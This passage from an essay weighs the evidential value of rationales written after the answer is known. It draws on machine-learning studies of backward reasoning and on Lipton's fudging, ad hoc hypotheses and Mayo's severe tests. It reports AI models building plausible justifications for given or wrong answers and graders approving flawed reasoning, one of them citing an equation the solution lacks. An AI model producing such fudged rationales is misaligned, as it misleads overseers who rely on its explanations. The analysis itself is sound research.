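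Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed doubt. On 100 problems, the model's unaided responses averaged 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", compared with 8.8 when the model could see the solution. A student model trained on the guided responses learns to write as if it already knew how to solve the problem, so it gets less practice at noticing its mistakes.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this account. Its researchers trained two models on 800 of their own correct responses, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. On AIME 2024, one model's score then fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other's from 16.7% to 3.3%. The exam has 30 problems, so these are losses of only two and four problems.

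Doubt may not be the whole explanation. The guided responses were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so they also gave the student less to learn from. The writer could also see every step of a solution, not just the answer. When Kim and colleagues showed the writer only the short final write-up, without the exploratory thinking behind it, the responses were nearly as long as the unaided ones and contained 159.8 words of doubt. Much of the harm may come from condensing someone else's working, which a writer who sees only the answer can't do.

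### Accurate explanations, worse predictions

Unlike mathematical answers, many real judgments don't follow from the question. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a health record whether someone would develop Alzheimer's or a related dementia within five years. They gave a language model each training record and its outcome, and the model wrote an explanation using only facts in the record. A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the record.

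The researchers trained some models to give only a prediction and others to write a rationale first. Across 504 combinations of settings, the average AUC, the measure used earlier for probes, was 0.734 for prediction alone, 0.604 with a free-form rationale first and 0.592 with a step-by-step one. Guessing would give 0.5, so writing a rationale first removed more than half of the models' advantage over chance.

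The best model with free-form rationales produced 86 false alarms among 853 test cases, compared with 26 for the best model that predicted directly. The direct model relied on specific warning signs such as delirium and Parkinson's disease, while the model with rationales gave more weight to signs of generally poor health, including eye disorders and duodenal ulcers. Su and colleagues suggest that a truthful explanation of a known outcome need not mention what distinguishes the patient from others. For example, high blood pressure may well have contributed to one person's dementia, but many people with high blood pressure never develop dementia.

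Changing the order removed the damage. The researchers used the same free-form rationales but trained the models to write them after the prediction:

| Model | Prediction only | Rationale, then prediction | Prediction, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

For both models, the version that answered first and rationalised afterwards made the best predictions. An overseer wanting a good forecast would have done better with an openly backward rationale than with one laid out like forward reasoning.

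Su and colleagues attribute this to how the rationales were written. The writer already had the outcome when explaining it, just as a model that predicts first already has a prediction to explain. A model that explains first has to imitate someone who knows the outcome, and may then follow its own mistaken explanation to a wrong prediction.

But the experiment included no models trained on rationales written without the outcome, so it can't show that backward construction caused the harm. Any rationale might do harm if a small model has to write it before answering. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) argues that small models make mistakes in their rationales, which then carry over into answers written afterwards. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) also found that student models did better when the rationale came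 after the answer.

Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with the same style of rationale in the prompt, instead of training on them, and the average AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.648. They take this as further evidence that the rationales were good, but they didn't test the examples without rationales, and five health records with their outcomes might have helped on their own. In a smaller test on cardiovascular disease, prediction alone also did better, at 0.669 against 0.632.

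### Where knowing the answer helped

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* without the loss of accuracy. Their models judged whether an image would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home". Larger models received each image, the message and a verdict based on several people's ratings, then wrote rationales from different angles. Some instructions required evidence both for and against the image's persuasiveness.

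The researchers trained four student models to write such rationales before deciding. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to persuasive and unpersuasive images, ranged from 72.5% to 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% for students trained on verdicts alone. The students trained to write rationales produced ones that supported their decisions about 9 percentage points more often than untrained models did. The share of rationales supported by the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%.

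The improvement in agreement is expected, because the writers of the training rationales knew the verdict and nearly always fitted the rationale to it, and the students learned to make the two match. Readers therefore see fewer explanations that contradict the decision, but a rationale can also match a wrong decision. Lee and colleagues also edited images to weaken the evidence that a rationale had cited. The trained students' confidence fell less often than the untrained models' did, mainly because of one of the four students. Better agreement therefore did not mean that the decisions depended more on the cited evidence.

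Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, had more success with mathematics and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explain solutions it could see, and rewarded it according to

reward = student's grasp of the solution − λ × gap between the two models' predictions.

The first term is higher when the explanation raises the probability a student model assigns to the correct solution. The second term compares the probabilities that the writer, who is given the solution, and the student, who is not, assign to each word of the explanation. The constant λ sets how heavily the gap between them is penalized. Without this penalty, a writer could earn a good reward by just repeating the solution.

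A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these explanations scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 42.4% on graduate-level science questions. A model trained on the same number of problems, with reasoning from a much larger model, scored 20.0% and 37.8%. The penalty resembles Peng and colleagues' measure of hidden dependence, since both compare predictions made with and without the answer. The scores suggest that a writer can start from the answer and still produce steps that someone without it could have taken.

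It is less clear that the student learns from the answer itself. In a related method, a copy of the student model sees the solution and supplies a target for every word the student writes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that copies shown only the problem often did as well or better. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the copy a solved but unrelated problem worked better than showing it the correct answer.

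### Checking an answer and defending it

Someone who starts from a proposed answer can either defend it or check it. Suppose the proposal is that 36 and 59 make 85. A defender looks for steps that lead to 85 and finds them by forgetting to carry the 1. A checker subtracts 59 from 85, gets 26 instead of 36, and rejects the answer. Both work backward, but only the checker is free to conclude that the answer is wrong.

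In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions to grade-school problems and another to prefer correct verdicts on proposed answers. Each model then solved new problems and checked its own answers.

| | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
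| Own right answers wrongly rejected | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Own wrong answers caught | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |

Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that solving and checking are separate skills, and that practice at checking makes verdicts more reliable. The second conclusion is doubtful. The model trained to check rejected fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones, so training mostly made it more likely to approve answers. Based on their sample sizes, about 93% of the answers the untrained model approved were right, compared with 90% after training. Rejections became more informative, however, since about 68% of rejected answers were wrong, up from 51%. The samples were small, at 350 problems for the untrained model and 250 for the trained one.

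Practice at checking can also improve solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions. The models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, close to the scores of copies trained to solve problems, which averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve problems. Chen and colleagues trained for much longer than Nikazad and Ramanujan. They also gave their models equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would have been right only half the time.

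A model asked to check a solution may end up defending it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models mathematics solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but the share of flawed solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

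One solution claimed that a collection of 60 vehicles included 20 trucks, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. Some of the other flaws were milder, such as a missing step, which a lenient grader might reasonably fill in. The 195 people in the study did little better than chance at judging solutions with missing steps. Overall, though, they judged the flawed solutions correctly 74.5% of the time, not far below the 80.8% of problems they could solve.

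Sun and colleagues then took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, raised the final answer by one, and left the reasoning alone. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. A grader should reject a wrong answer, so the models' mistake was accepting the same steps earlier because they led to the right number.

### Good lessons and sound arguments

All the training experiments judge rationales by how well a student performs after studying hundreds or thousands of them. This is a sensible way to choose training material, but a sound argument can still teach a student poorly. The proof about odd numbers takes one line and doesn't show how anyone would think of it. A student that has to find such proofs might learn more from a page of failed attempts, though those attempts wouldn't make the proof any more valid. The dementia rationales satisfied a clinician but still produced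 worse predictions.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model trained on medical reasoning and found that its answers improved while its reasoning steps got worse. When the researchers cut the model's reasoning short, as in the truncation tests described earlier, they found that it settled on an answer later than it had before the training. With no reasoning at all, the average probability of its eventual answer had fallen from 0.75 to 0.64. These results are evidence against the idea that the model had begun to choose its answer first and justify it afterwards.

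A student model's score also depends on the rationales' length and style, the range of questions, and how well the writer's way of reasoning suits the student. So if backward rationales as a group train a model badly, that is only weak evidence that a particular one is unsound.

Peng and colleagues used a more direct test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the rationales in 500 examples without seeing the answers. Both rated outline-first reasoning as more self-contained than plain backward reasoning. Withholding the answer removes one source of the bias that Sun and colleagues found, but not all of the bias, because a capable judge can work out the answer itself.

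## Fudging and the weighing of simplicity, coherence and other virtues

A judge who can't see the answer has to assess a rationale on its merits, which in arithmetic means checking whether each step follows. Explanations of a patient's symptoms or a planet's motion can rarely be checked so cleanly, so people compare them by their *theoretical virtues*, such as simplicity, coherence with what we already know, and scope. The philosopher Peter Lipton thought that building an explanation towards a known result tends to weaken these virtues, and that the people judging it often don't notice.

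### Building to a required result

Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, begins with the conflict between wanting a theory to fit a large and varied body of evidence and wanting it to be simple. Either is easy to achieve alone. An encyclopedia agrees with a huge number of facts but makes an ugly theory, and anyone can write down a simple theory if it doesn't have to fit the evidence. Achieving both is hard, and a scientist who can't may sacrifice one to get the other.

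Someone who already has the data knows what her theory must produce. If the natural version doesn't produce it, she can add a complication that does, perhaps without realising that this makes the theory worse. Lipton calls this *fudging*. Someone making a prediction doesn't know the result, so she can't tell which complication would help and has no reason to depart from the simplest version of her theory. If that version turns out to be right, it has fitted the evidence without any loss of simplicity.

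It follows that theories built to fit their evidence are more likely to contain a fudge. The argument also needs the claim that readers sometimes miss a fudge, because a reader who always spotted one could mark the theory down for it without knowing the theory's history. If readers do miss some, learning that the author knew the result in advance gives them a reason to suspect a defect they haven't found. This is a form of weak predictivism, because prediction matters only as a sign that the theory has no hidden defect.

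Chemists in the eighteenth century, for example, believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston, so they expected a material to weigh less after burning. Some metals turned out to weigh more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory answered that phlogiston had negative weight. That gave the right result for the metals, but nothing else they knew of had negative weight, and the new assumption made it harder to explain why many materials do get lighter when they burn. It is hard to imagine anyone thinking of negative weight before hearing about the metals.

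Lipton has another argument for prediction, which is easy to confuse with the fudging argument. Scientists can choose which predictions to test, and they tend to choose ones that allow precise measurement or add a new kind of evidence, whereas they have to take existing data as they find them. This explains why predictions as a group make better evidence, but not why any particular fact would have counted for more if the scientist had predicted it, which the fudging argument is meant to show.

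He compares the predictor to a doctor in a double-blind trial, whose judgement is more reliable because the doctor doesn't know which patients took the drug. Forensic work provides some evidence that knowing the expected answer can affect even trained people. Jellema (2021), in *The values of prediction in criminal cases*, cites research in which fingerprint examiners were less likely to report a match after hearing that the suspect had a solid alibi, which is relevant to guilt but not to whether two prints look alike.

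Jellema applies Lipton's argument to criminal investigations and adds two causes of fudging. Investigators who have become attached to a suspect may explain away a contrary witness by saying the witness lied, without being able to say why. They may also try to match every witness's account exactly when some witnesses have misremembered. This requires a convoluted story, much as a curve that passes through every measurement has to follow the errors.

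The argument also assumes that an explanation becomes less likely to be true when it loses simplicity or coherence. This is fairly clear for coherence, since negative weight conflicts with things we have good reason to believe. It is also clear when the fudge is an extra assumption, because adding a claim to a theory can never make the whole more probable. The link to truth is harder to defend for simplicity in general. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls an explanation lovely when it would provide a lot of understanding if true, and admits it is unclear why we should expect to live in "the loveliest of all possible worlds". Someone who thinks simplicity is only a convenience could agree that accommodators sacrifice it but deny that this makes their explanations less likely to be true.

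### Three senses of "ad hoc"

People often express this kind of suspicion by calling an explanation ad hoc. Lipton thinks the label is not evidence against a theory by itself. In the literal Latin sense of "purpose-built", every accommodating theory is ad hoc by definition, so the word adds no reason for doubt. Philosophers also use it to mean that a theory is poorly supported, but then the critic is assuming what is in dispute.

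Elie Zahar made the charge more precise in 1973 by separating three versions of it:

- A hypothesis is *ad hoc₁* if it has no testable consequences beyond those of the theory it modifies.
- It is *ad hoc₂* if it has new consequences but nobody has confirmed any of them, either because nobody has looked or because they turned out false.
- It is *ad hoc₃* if it changes the theory in a way that goes against the theory's own basic approach.

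The model diagnosed an infection in a patient without a fever. An explanation that this infection leaves no detectable trace would have been ad hoc₁. The explanation that a painkiller hid the fever is better, because a painkiller should appear in the medication chart, but its premise is ad hoc₂ until someone finds the painkiller listed. Negative weight is closest to ad hoc₃, because the phlogiston theory relied on the ordinary idea of a substance and negative weight clashed with that idea.

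An overseer can deal with an untestable premise by asking what else would be true if it were true, and can check an untested one against the chart. It is harder to judge whether a premise coheres with everything else we know, and fudging damages coherence, among other things.

An ad hoc hypothesis can be true. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in radioactive decay. He worked backward from a result he needed, as Adams and Leverrier had with Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the neutrino as an example of an ad hoc rescue, but experimenters detected it in 1956.

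### Inspecting the explanation instead

If fudging makes an explanation worse, a careful reader should be able to see that. Rubin (2022) makes this point about *HARKing*, or hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers present a hypothesis they took from their data as though they had started with it. Rubin argues that readers can criticise the quality of the hypothesis, and the methods and statistics used to test it, without knowing when the researcher thought of it. Similarly, a chemist could find negative weight absurd without knowing the idea's history.

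Lipton replied that this overrates scientists' abilities and, in a passage Jellema quotes, that it underestimates "the complexity of the factors" that determine how well the data support a hypothesis. He distinguished the support people judge an explanation to have from the support it actually has. A scientist who has just managed to make a theory fit may find the result perfectly coherent when it isn't.

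In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this reply, the scientist is mistaken about the theory, but colleagues may see it more accurately. The theory's history would give the scientist a reason to distrust the impression that everything fits, but colleagues who see the theory accurately wouldn't need to know it. The history would help colleagues only if they too could miss a fudge.

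How much inspection helps depends on how many fudges readers miss. Suppose that 40% of accommodating explanations contain a fudge, compared with 10% of those that predicted their evidence, and that a reader never objects to a sound explanation. The table gives the chance that an explanation contains a fudge after the reader has inspected it and found nothing wrong.

| Share of fudges the reader spots | Accommodating explanation | Predictive explanation |
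|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 3% | 0.6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Where an explanation came from is irrelevant only to a reader who spots every fudge. A reader who spots 70% should still care, because an accommodating explanation is about 13 percentage points more likely to contain one. For a reader who spots 95%, the difference is under 3 points and would seldom change a decision, though the accommodating explanation is still more than five times as likely to contain a fudge.

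Lipton's argument depends on readers missing fudges, and Syrjänen thinks the evidence is against him. Lipton gave no example in which a fudge fooled scientists. Editors in management research complain that HARKing produces contorted theories and loosely defined concepts, but also say it leaves "telltale signs" that lead reviewers to reject the paper. Syrjänen adds that a fudge that does get through should do little harm, because fudged hypotheses tend to be narrow, such as the imaginary hypothesis that prejudice raises self-esteem only among black women aged 50 or over. A false hypothesis that is simple and sweeping could mislead far more people.

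The editors know only about the fudges they caught, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Jellema also offers a possible example of the kind Syrjänen asks for. In the trial over the 1999 murder of Hae Min Lee, an American student, the prosecution relied on a list of phone calls and a witness who had changed his story several times. Jellema argues that the prosecution's account contained illogical jumps in time, and uses the case to show how everyone at a trial can overlook a fudge. Jellema takes no position on whether the jury convicted the right person. One contested reading of one trial doesn't establish much, but it suggests that intelligent people with a strong motive to find faults can miss them.

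The evidence about AI readers is better, and it favours Lipton. Sun and colleagues found that the leading models they tested often accepted faulty reasoning when it ended at a correct answer. Not all of those flaws were fudges, but models that miss so many flaws belong in the part of the table where an explanation's history still matters.

The narrowness of a fudge is also not very reassuring when the explanation is a rationale. The claim "this patient took a painkiller" is very narrow, but it could still lead a doctor to treat an infection that isn't there.

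Syrjänen accepts one exception, for models that nobody can properly inspect. Climate scientists can't represent every process directly, so they adjust some of a model's settings until its output matches past climate. They often can't tell whether the match comes from correct physics or from errors that cancel out. A match with data they didn't use for tuning is a somewhat better sign, but Syrjänen thinks it is only modest support, because nobody knows why the model succeeded or whether it will still succeed at much higher carbon dioxide levels.

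A rationale is easier to inspect than a climate model because all of its claims are on the page, but not every reader can judge those claims. Anyone can check the carrying argument for 36 plus 59, so it doesn't matter when the writer thought of it. A specialist can probably tell whether a painkiller would hide a particular infection's fever, but a patient probably can't, so the patient should care more about whether the writer already had the diagnosis.

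### Choosing the weights afterwards

Someone who wants an explanation to win can also change the standard of comparison instead of the explanation. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1977 essay that scientists broadly agree that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. But they can still disagree about which theory is better, because they can understand the same virtue differently and give the virtues different weights when those virtues conflict.

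Kuhn's example was the choice between an Earth-centred and a sun-centred system of the planets. Lipton uses the extra circles of the Earth-centred system as his standard example of a fudge, but Jellema notes that Kuhn had earlier denied that Copernicus's system was any simpler or more accurate. In the 1977 essay, Kuhn explained that which system is simpler depends on how you measure simplicity. Calculating a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system. To explain only the rough features of the planets' motion, such as the backward motion of Mars, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and the older system needed two. An astronomer who had already taken a side could choose the measure that favoured that side.

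Lipton says much the same about simplicity in general. Philosophers do not agree on how to analyze it, and some suspect that the same explanation can be simple in one formulation and complex in another.

Even when everyone agrees on how explanations score for each virtue, the weight given to each virtue can decide which explanation comes out ahead. Suppose a judge marks explanations X and Y out of ten for fit, simplicity and scope. X could win if fit counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, while Y could win if simplicity counts for half instead.

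| | Fit | Simplicity | Scope | Total if fit counts for half | Total if simplicity counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7.0 | 5.75 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 |

Both sets of weights are respectable, and each produces a different winner. If scope keeps its weight of 0.25 and fit has weight w, simplicity gets the remaining 0.75 − w, and

X's lead over Y = 3w − 5(0.75 − w) + 0.25 = 8w − 3.5.

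X therefore wins whenever w is above 0.4375. A judge who prefers X needs only to say that fit matters somewhat more than simplicity, and a judge who prefers Y can just as reasonably say that the two matter equally.

This is harder to detect than a fudge. Any chemist could see the negative weight in the phlogiston theory, but even the closest inspection of X would find nothing wrong, because X really does deserve a 9 for fit. The only sign of trouble would be that the judge chose the weights after seeing which explanation those weights favoured.

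Choosing the weights can't make every explanation win. One that scored 5, 3 and 4 would lose to X under any weights, because X beats it on every virtue. A reader who has all the marks doesn't need to know when the judge chose the weights, because the reader can work out that X wins only if w is above 0.4375, and then ask whether there is a reason to put it there that has nothing to do with X. But most rationales don't include all the marks. The manager's page, for example, left out how the other five applicants compared and anything they did better.

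The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied this kind of hiring decision in experiments published in 2005. Participants assessed men and women for jobs commonly associated with one sex, such as police chief. They favoured the sex that fitted the stereotype. They did this by changing their view of what the job required to match the favoured candidate's credentials, rather than by seeing different strengths in the men and women. If a male candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, they could decide that a police chief needed to be streetwise.

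In one experiment, when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased choices and weren't only an excuse for them. Caution is sensible with any single set of experiments in this field, since Syrjänen cites an estimate that only about 9% of the effects social psychologists look for are real.

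Committing to criteria first works for the same reason that prediction does in Lipton's argument, because nobody can fit the criteria to a candidate they know nothing about. But it doesn't make the criteria good. A manager could commit in advance to hiring the tallest applicant and apply that standard fairly, even though height is irrelevant to the job. Changing the criteria later can also be right. If the interviews reveal that most of the company's customers speak Spanish, the manager should use that information. The manager would then need to reconsider all six applicants by the new standard, including any Spanish speaker who had seemed weak before.

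### Reasoning forced to a wrong answer

School mathematics leaves little room for arguing about how much weight each virtue deserves. A writer who must reach a wrong answer has to put the mistake somewhere in the steps, so these problems are convenient for finding fudging by language models. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of students' errors for testing AI tutors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a wrong answer, and told it to write as a confident seventh-grader, aged about twelve, who makes one plausible mistake. The student had to commit to that mistake from the first sentence, and all the arithmetic had to be correct.

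In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The model called the number in the package x, wrote x − 3 + 5 = 12, and correctly found that x was 10. But its answer had to end at 4, so it continued, "But since she used 3 of her original spoons", and subtracted 6. The 6 appears nowhere in the problem and served only to get from 10 to 4, just as the chemists used negative weight only to get from a loss to a gain.

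Ikram and colleagues generated 26,584 of these texts and had another model, acting as an experienced teacher, rate how realistic each one was from 1 to 5. This model had to give the lowest mark to any text that solved the problem and then abruptly changed course, or that forced the result with broken arithmetic or invented numbers. It gave 67.3% of the texts the highest mark and 23.8% the lowest.

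They also used a test that doesn't depend on how convincing a text sounds. They hid the final answer and told a second model to continue the reasoning, following the student's logic and leaving any mistakes alone. If the text leads to 4, the second model should arrive at 4. It reached the intended answer for only 42.9% of the texts. At least 24.4% of all the texts must therefore have received the highest mark for realism and failed this test. Ikram and colleagues conclude that a text's plausibility is a poor guide to whether it leads to its answer.

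The figures support a milder conclusion, because the second model makes mistakes of its own. The researchers had trained this small model for the task, and on separate test cases it recovered the student's answer only 70.2% of the time. If the 67.3% of texts with the highest mark all led properly to their targets and none of the others did, a model with that success rate would recover about 47% of the answers, not far above the 42.9% that the second model actually recovered. The comparison is rough because the test cases came from a different writer, but the second model's mistakes may account for much of the gap between 67.3% and 42.9%.

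A more capable reader would not have solved this problem. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the student's wrong answer in only 21.6% of the test cases. In 70.4% it gave the correct answer instead, repairing the reasoning when it should have followed it. If the hidden answer were correct, a capable reader could reach it without using the rationale, so a worthless rationale would pass the test. Using a wrong answer as the target avoids this, because a reader is unlikely to arrive at 4 spoons unless the text leads there.

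A text can pass the test with bad steps, because the test checks only whether the text leads to its answer. In one text that passed both checks, a driver has 90 miles left and an hour to cover them. The student works out that he must average 90 miles an hour, then switches to 60 because he has already been driving at 60. In another, the student correctly finds that there are enough beads for 11 bracelets, then doubles the number without justification to reach the required 22. Both texts seem to have the same fault as the spoon problem, and the model acting as a teacher missed it. The second model didn't catch it either, since anyone who reads "11 × 2" will get 22. Hiding the answer exposes a fudge only if the crucial step is also hidden or missing from the text. If a rationale states its fudge openly, as in "a painkiller hid the fever", a reader can easily follow it to the conclusion.

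We can't infer from this failure rate how often models fudge in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose wrong targets, which had no sound derivation, and asked for mistakes. A model defending a correct answer can argue for it honestly and may well do so.

But the model's instructions told it to reply that the answer was unreachable if no single plausible mistake would produce it. Twelve attempts at each of the 2,220 problems would have made 26,640 texts, and the researchers report 26,584, so unless they replaced some refusals with new attempts, the model gave that reply at most 56 times. It nearly always wrote a path to the number it had been given, including thousands of times when the teacher then gave that path the lowest possible mark.

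## How easily a wrong answer could have been justified

Claude found a path to nearly every wrong number that Ikram and colleagues set as a target. If a writer can do that for wrong answers, a plausible path is weak evidence that an answer is right, even when the reader finds no fault in it. The reader also has to consider how likely the writer was to produce an equally convincing path if the answer were wrong.

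### What makes a test severe

Deborah Mayo, the philosopher of statistics who answered Giere, has built a theory of evidence around this idea. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) says a hypothesis passes a *severe* test when the data fit it and the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

*Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996) begins with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports. Investigators found a piece of the truck's chassis with an identification number, which led them to the man who had rented the truck. The callers and the investigators both fitted their claims to facts they already knew. But anyone could have made one of those calls, whereas the number would almost certainly have led to someone else if someone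 else had rented the truck.

Mayo imagines a trial in which the defence lawyer argues that the evidence fits the accused only because the investigators built their theory to account for it. That is true, and in one sense it explains the fit, but it doesn't show whether the evidence rules out the ways the theory could be wrong.

On Mayo's account, Giere made much the same mistake as the lawyer. He overlooked her distinction between finding a hypothesis that fits whatever the data are and finding one that fits whether or not it is true. Suppose Mayo adds up the scores of everyone in her logic class on the SAT, an American university entrance test, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. Her method would have produced an average that fitted the scores whatever they had been, but it would never have passed a wrong average.

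An explanation for an awkward result can also pass a severe test. In 1919, one set of eclipse photographs from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein, and astronomers set it aside because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. This explanation was as convenient for them as the hidden painkiller was for the model's diagnosis, but Mayo thinks they had good enough evidence of the damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hudson replied that there were legitimate reasons at the time to doubt the explanation. He thinks we should start out suspicious of any hypothesis built to fit the data.

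Suspicion is clearly right in another of Mayo's cases, which *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo, 1996) takes from the social scientist Leslie Kish. In the late 1940s, researchers compared how parents had nursed, weaned and toilet-trained their infants with the children's later personalities. They ran 460 tests and found 18 statistically significant differences, meaning differences so large that chance alone would produce them at most 5% of the time. Late bladder training went with little nail biting, for instance, and gradual weaning with high social standards. But in 460 tests, chance alone would be expected to produce 23 significant results, more than the researchers found. Someone who read only about the nail biting would not have known this.

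Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo applies one definition of severity to the class average and another to Kish's case. If bladder training has nothing to do with nail biting, the chance of a significant difference in nail biting is still 5%, however many other traits the researchers examined. Judged by that chance alone, the claim that they are linked passed a fairly severe test. If we instead ask how likely the whole search was to produce something that fits, the claim about the class average seems to fail as well, because a set of scores always has an average.

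Mayo replies that we should judge the rule someone used to reach a claim by how often that rule passes false claims. Averaging never does, but searching through hundreds of pairs of variables very often does. This seems the right way to judge a rationale too. The director should ask what the manager would have written about a weaker applicant, as well as how likely these particular sentences are to be false.

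### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

A false claim's chance of passing is only half of what the director needs. A rationale supports an answer to the extent that a passing rationale is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong:

ratio = P(a passing rationale is found, if the answer is right) / P(a passing rationale is found, if the answer is wrong).

Bayes's theorem then gives the new odds that the answer is right:

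odds after reading = odds before reading × ratio.

Suppose the director thinks there is a 60% chance that the applicant is the best of the six, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The manager worked through some notes before choosing, and the notes favour this applicant and pass the director's checks. Say the chance of both was 90% if the applicant is the best and 20% if not. That result is 4.5 times as likely if the applicant is the best, so the odds rise to 6.75 to 1 and the director should now be 87% confident.

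Now suppose the manager chose first and wrote the page the next morning. A capable writer who already knows the conclusion might satisfy the director 95% of the time if the chosen applicant is the best and 80% of the time if not. The ratio of those rates is only about 1.19, so the director's confidence rises from 60% to 64%.

These figures are invented, but they show how the same justification can deserve different weight depending on how it was written. The backward writer is slightly better at defending the right applicant, but is also four times as likely to succeed in defending the wrong one, which matters much more. If the manager could defend any applicant, the ratio would be 1 and the director's confidence would stay at 60%.

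Stricter standards don't necessarily help. If the director rejected nine in ten of the pages that now pass, regardless of whom they were about, the chances of passing would fall to 9.5% and 8%. Their ratio would be unchanged, and so would the 64%. A check is useful only if it rejects defences of wrong answers more often than defences of right ones.

A failed defence can be more informative than a successful one. If the manager tried and failed to write a page that passed, the ratio would be 5% to 20%, and the director's confidence should drop from 60% to 27%. But the manager is unlikely to send the director a failed draft.

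### Trying until something passes

Hidden failures matter even more when the writer can keep trying. If a single attempt to defend a wrong answer passes with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Mayo cites a calculation by the social scientist Hanan Selvin. A researcher examines twenty differences, none of them real, and reports one that is significant at the 5% level. The chance of finding at least one such difference is 64%, not 5%.

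Suppose a rationale has the same chance of passing as the manager's notes, 90% if the answer is right and 20% if it is wrong. The director sees one rationale that passed and never learns about the other attempts.

| Attempts | Chance that a right answer passes at least once | Chance that a wrong answer passes at least once | Director's confidence, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 87% |
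| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 63% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 60% |

If a manager needs twenty attempts to produce a rationale that passes a check, that rationale gives almost no support to the conclusion, even though every attempt faced the same check. This is true even if the manager was honest in every attempt.

The result changes a lot if the director learns about the other attempts. If all five passed, the director should be more than 99.9% confident that the answer is right. If only one of the five passed, the director should be more than 99% confident that it is wrong, because a right answer would hardly ever fail four times.

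Attempts are rarely independent, and Selvin gave the same warning about tests on a single set of records. Five rationales from one model may all contain the same flaw, so a reader who catches it in one will catch it in all five. The chance that a wrong answer gets through would then be closer to 20% than to 67%. But a writer who learns why the reader rejected each draft could raise the chance above 67%.

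Glymour and three colleagues raised a different objection in 1987, when they defended computer programs that search data for correlations and test them on the same data. They questioned judging a search by the worst case, in which nothing in the data is really connected, because researchers usually search when they have good reason to expect a connection. Mayo still thinks the argument against such searches is sound, since researchers should not report a 5% risk of error when the real risk is far higher.

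Glymour and colleagues are right that the starting point matters. A weak page poses little risk to a director who was already 99% sure of the applicant. But an overseer's worst case is that the answer is wrong, and nobody would need to read a rationale if that were only a remote possibility.

### Hypotheses formed after the results

HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, can hide a search like the one in Kish's case. In *p-hacking*, researchers start with a hypothesis and try different measures, subgroups and analyses until one gives a significant result. Either way, the reader sees one success and can't tell how many attempts it took.

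Worry about such practices grew after 2011, when a leading psychology journal published apparent evidence of extrasensory perception. Researchers in several disciplines then tried to repeat published experiments from their fields. According to Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism*, fewer than half of the findings were replicated in psychology and in cancer biology, compared with about 61% in economics and 70% in experimental philosophy.

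Many reformers recommend *preregistration*, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analyses in a public archive before collecting data. Choi describes HARKing and p-hacking as accommodation disguised as prediction, and thinks every form of predictivism gives a reason to preregister. Readers can use a registered plan to see which row of the table above applies.

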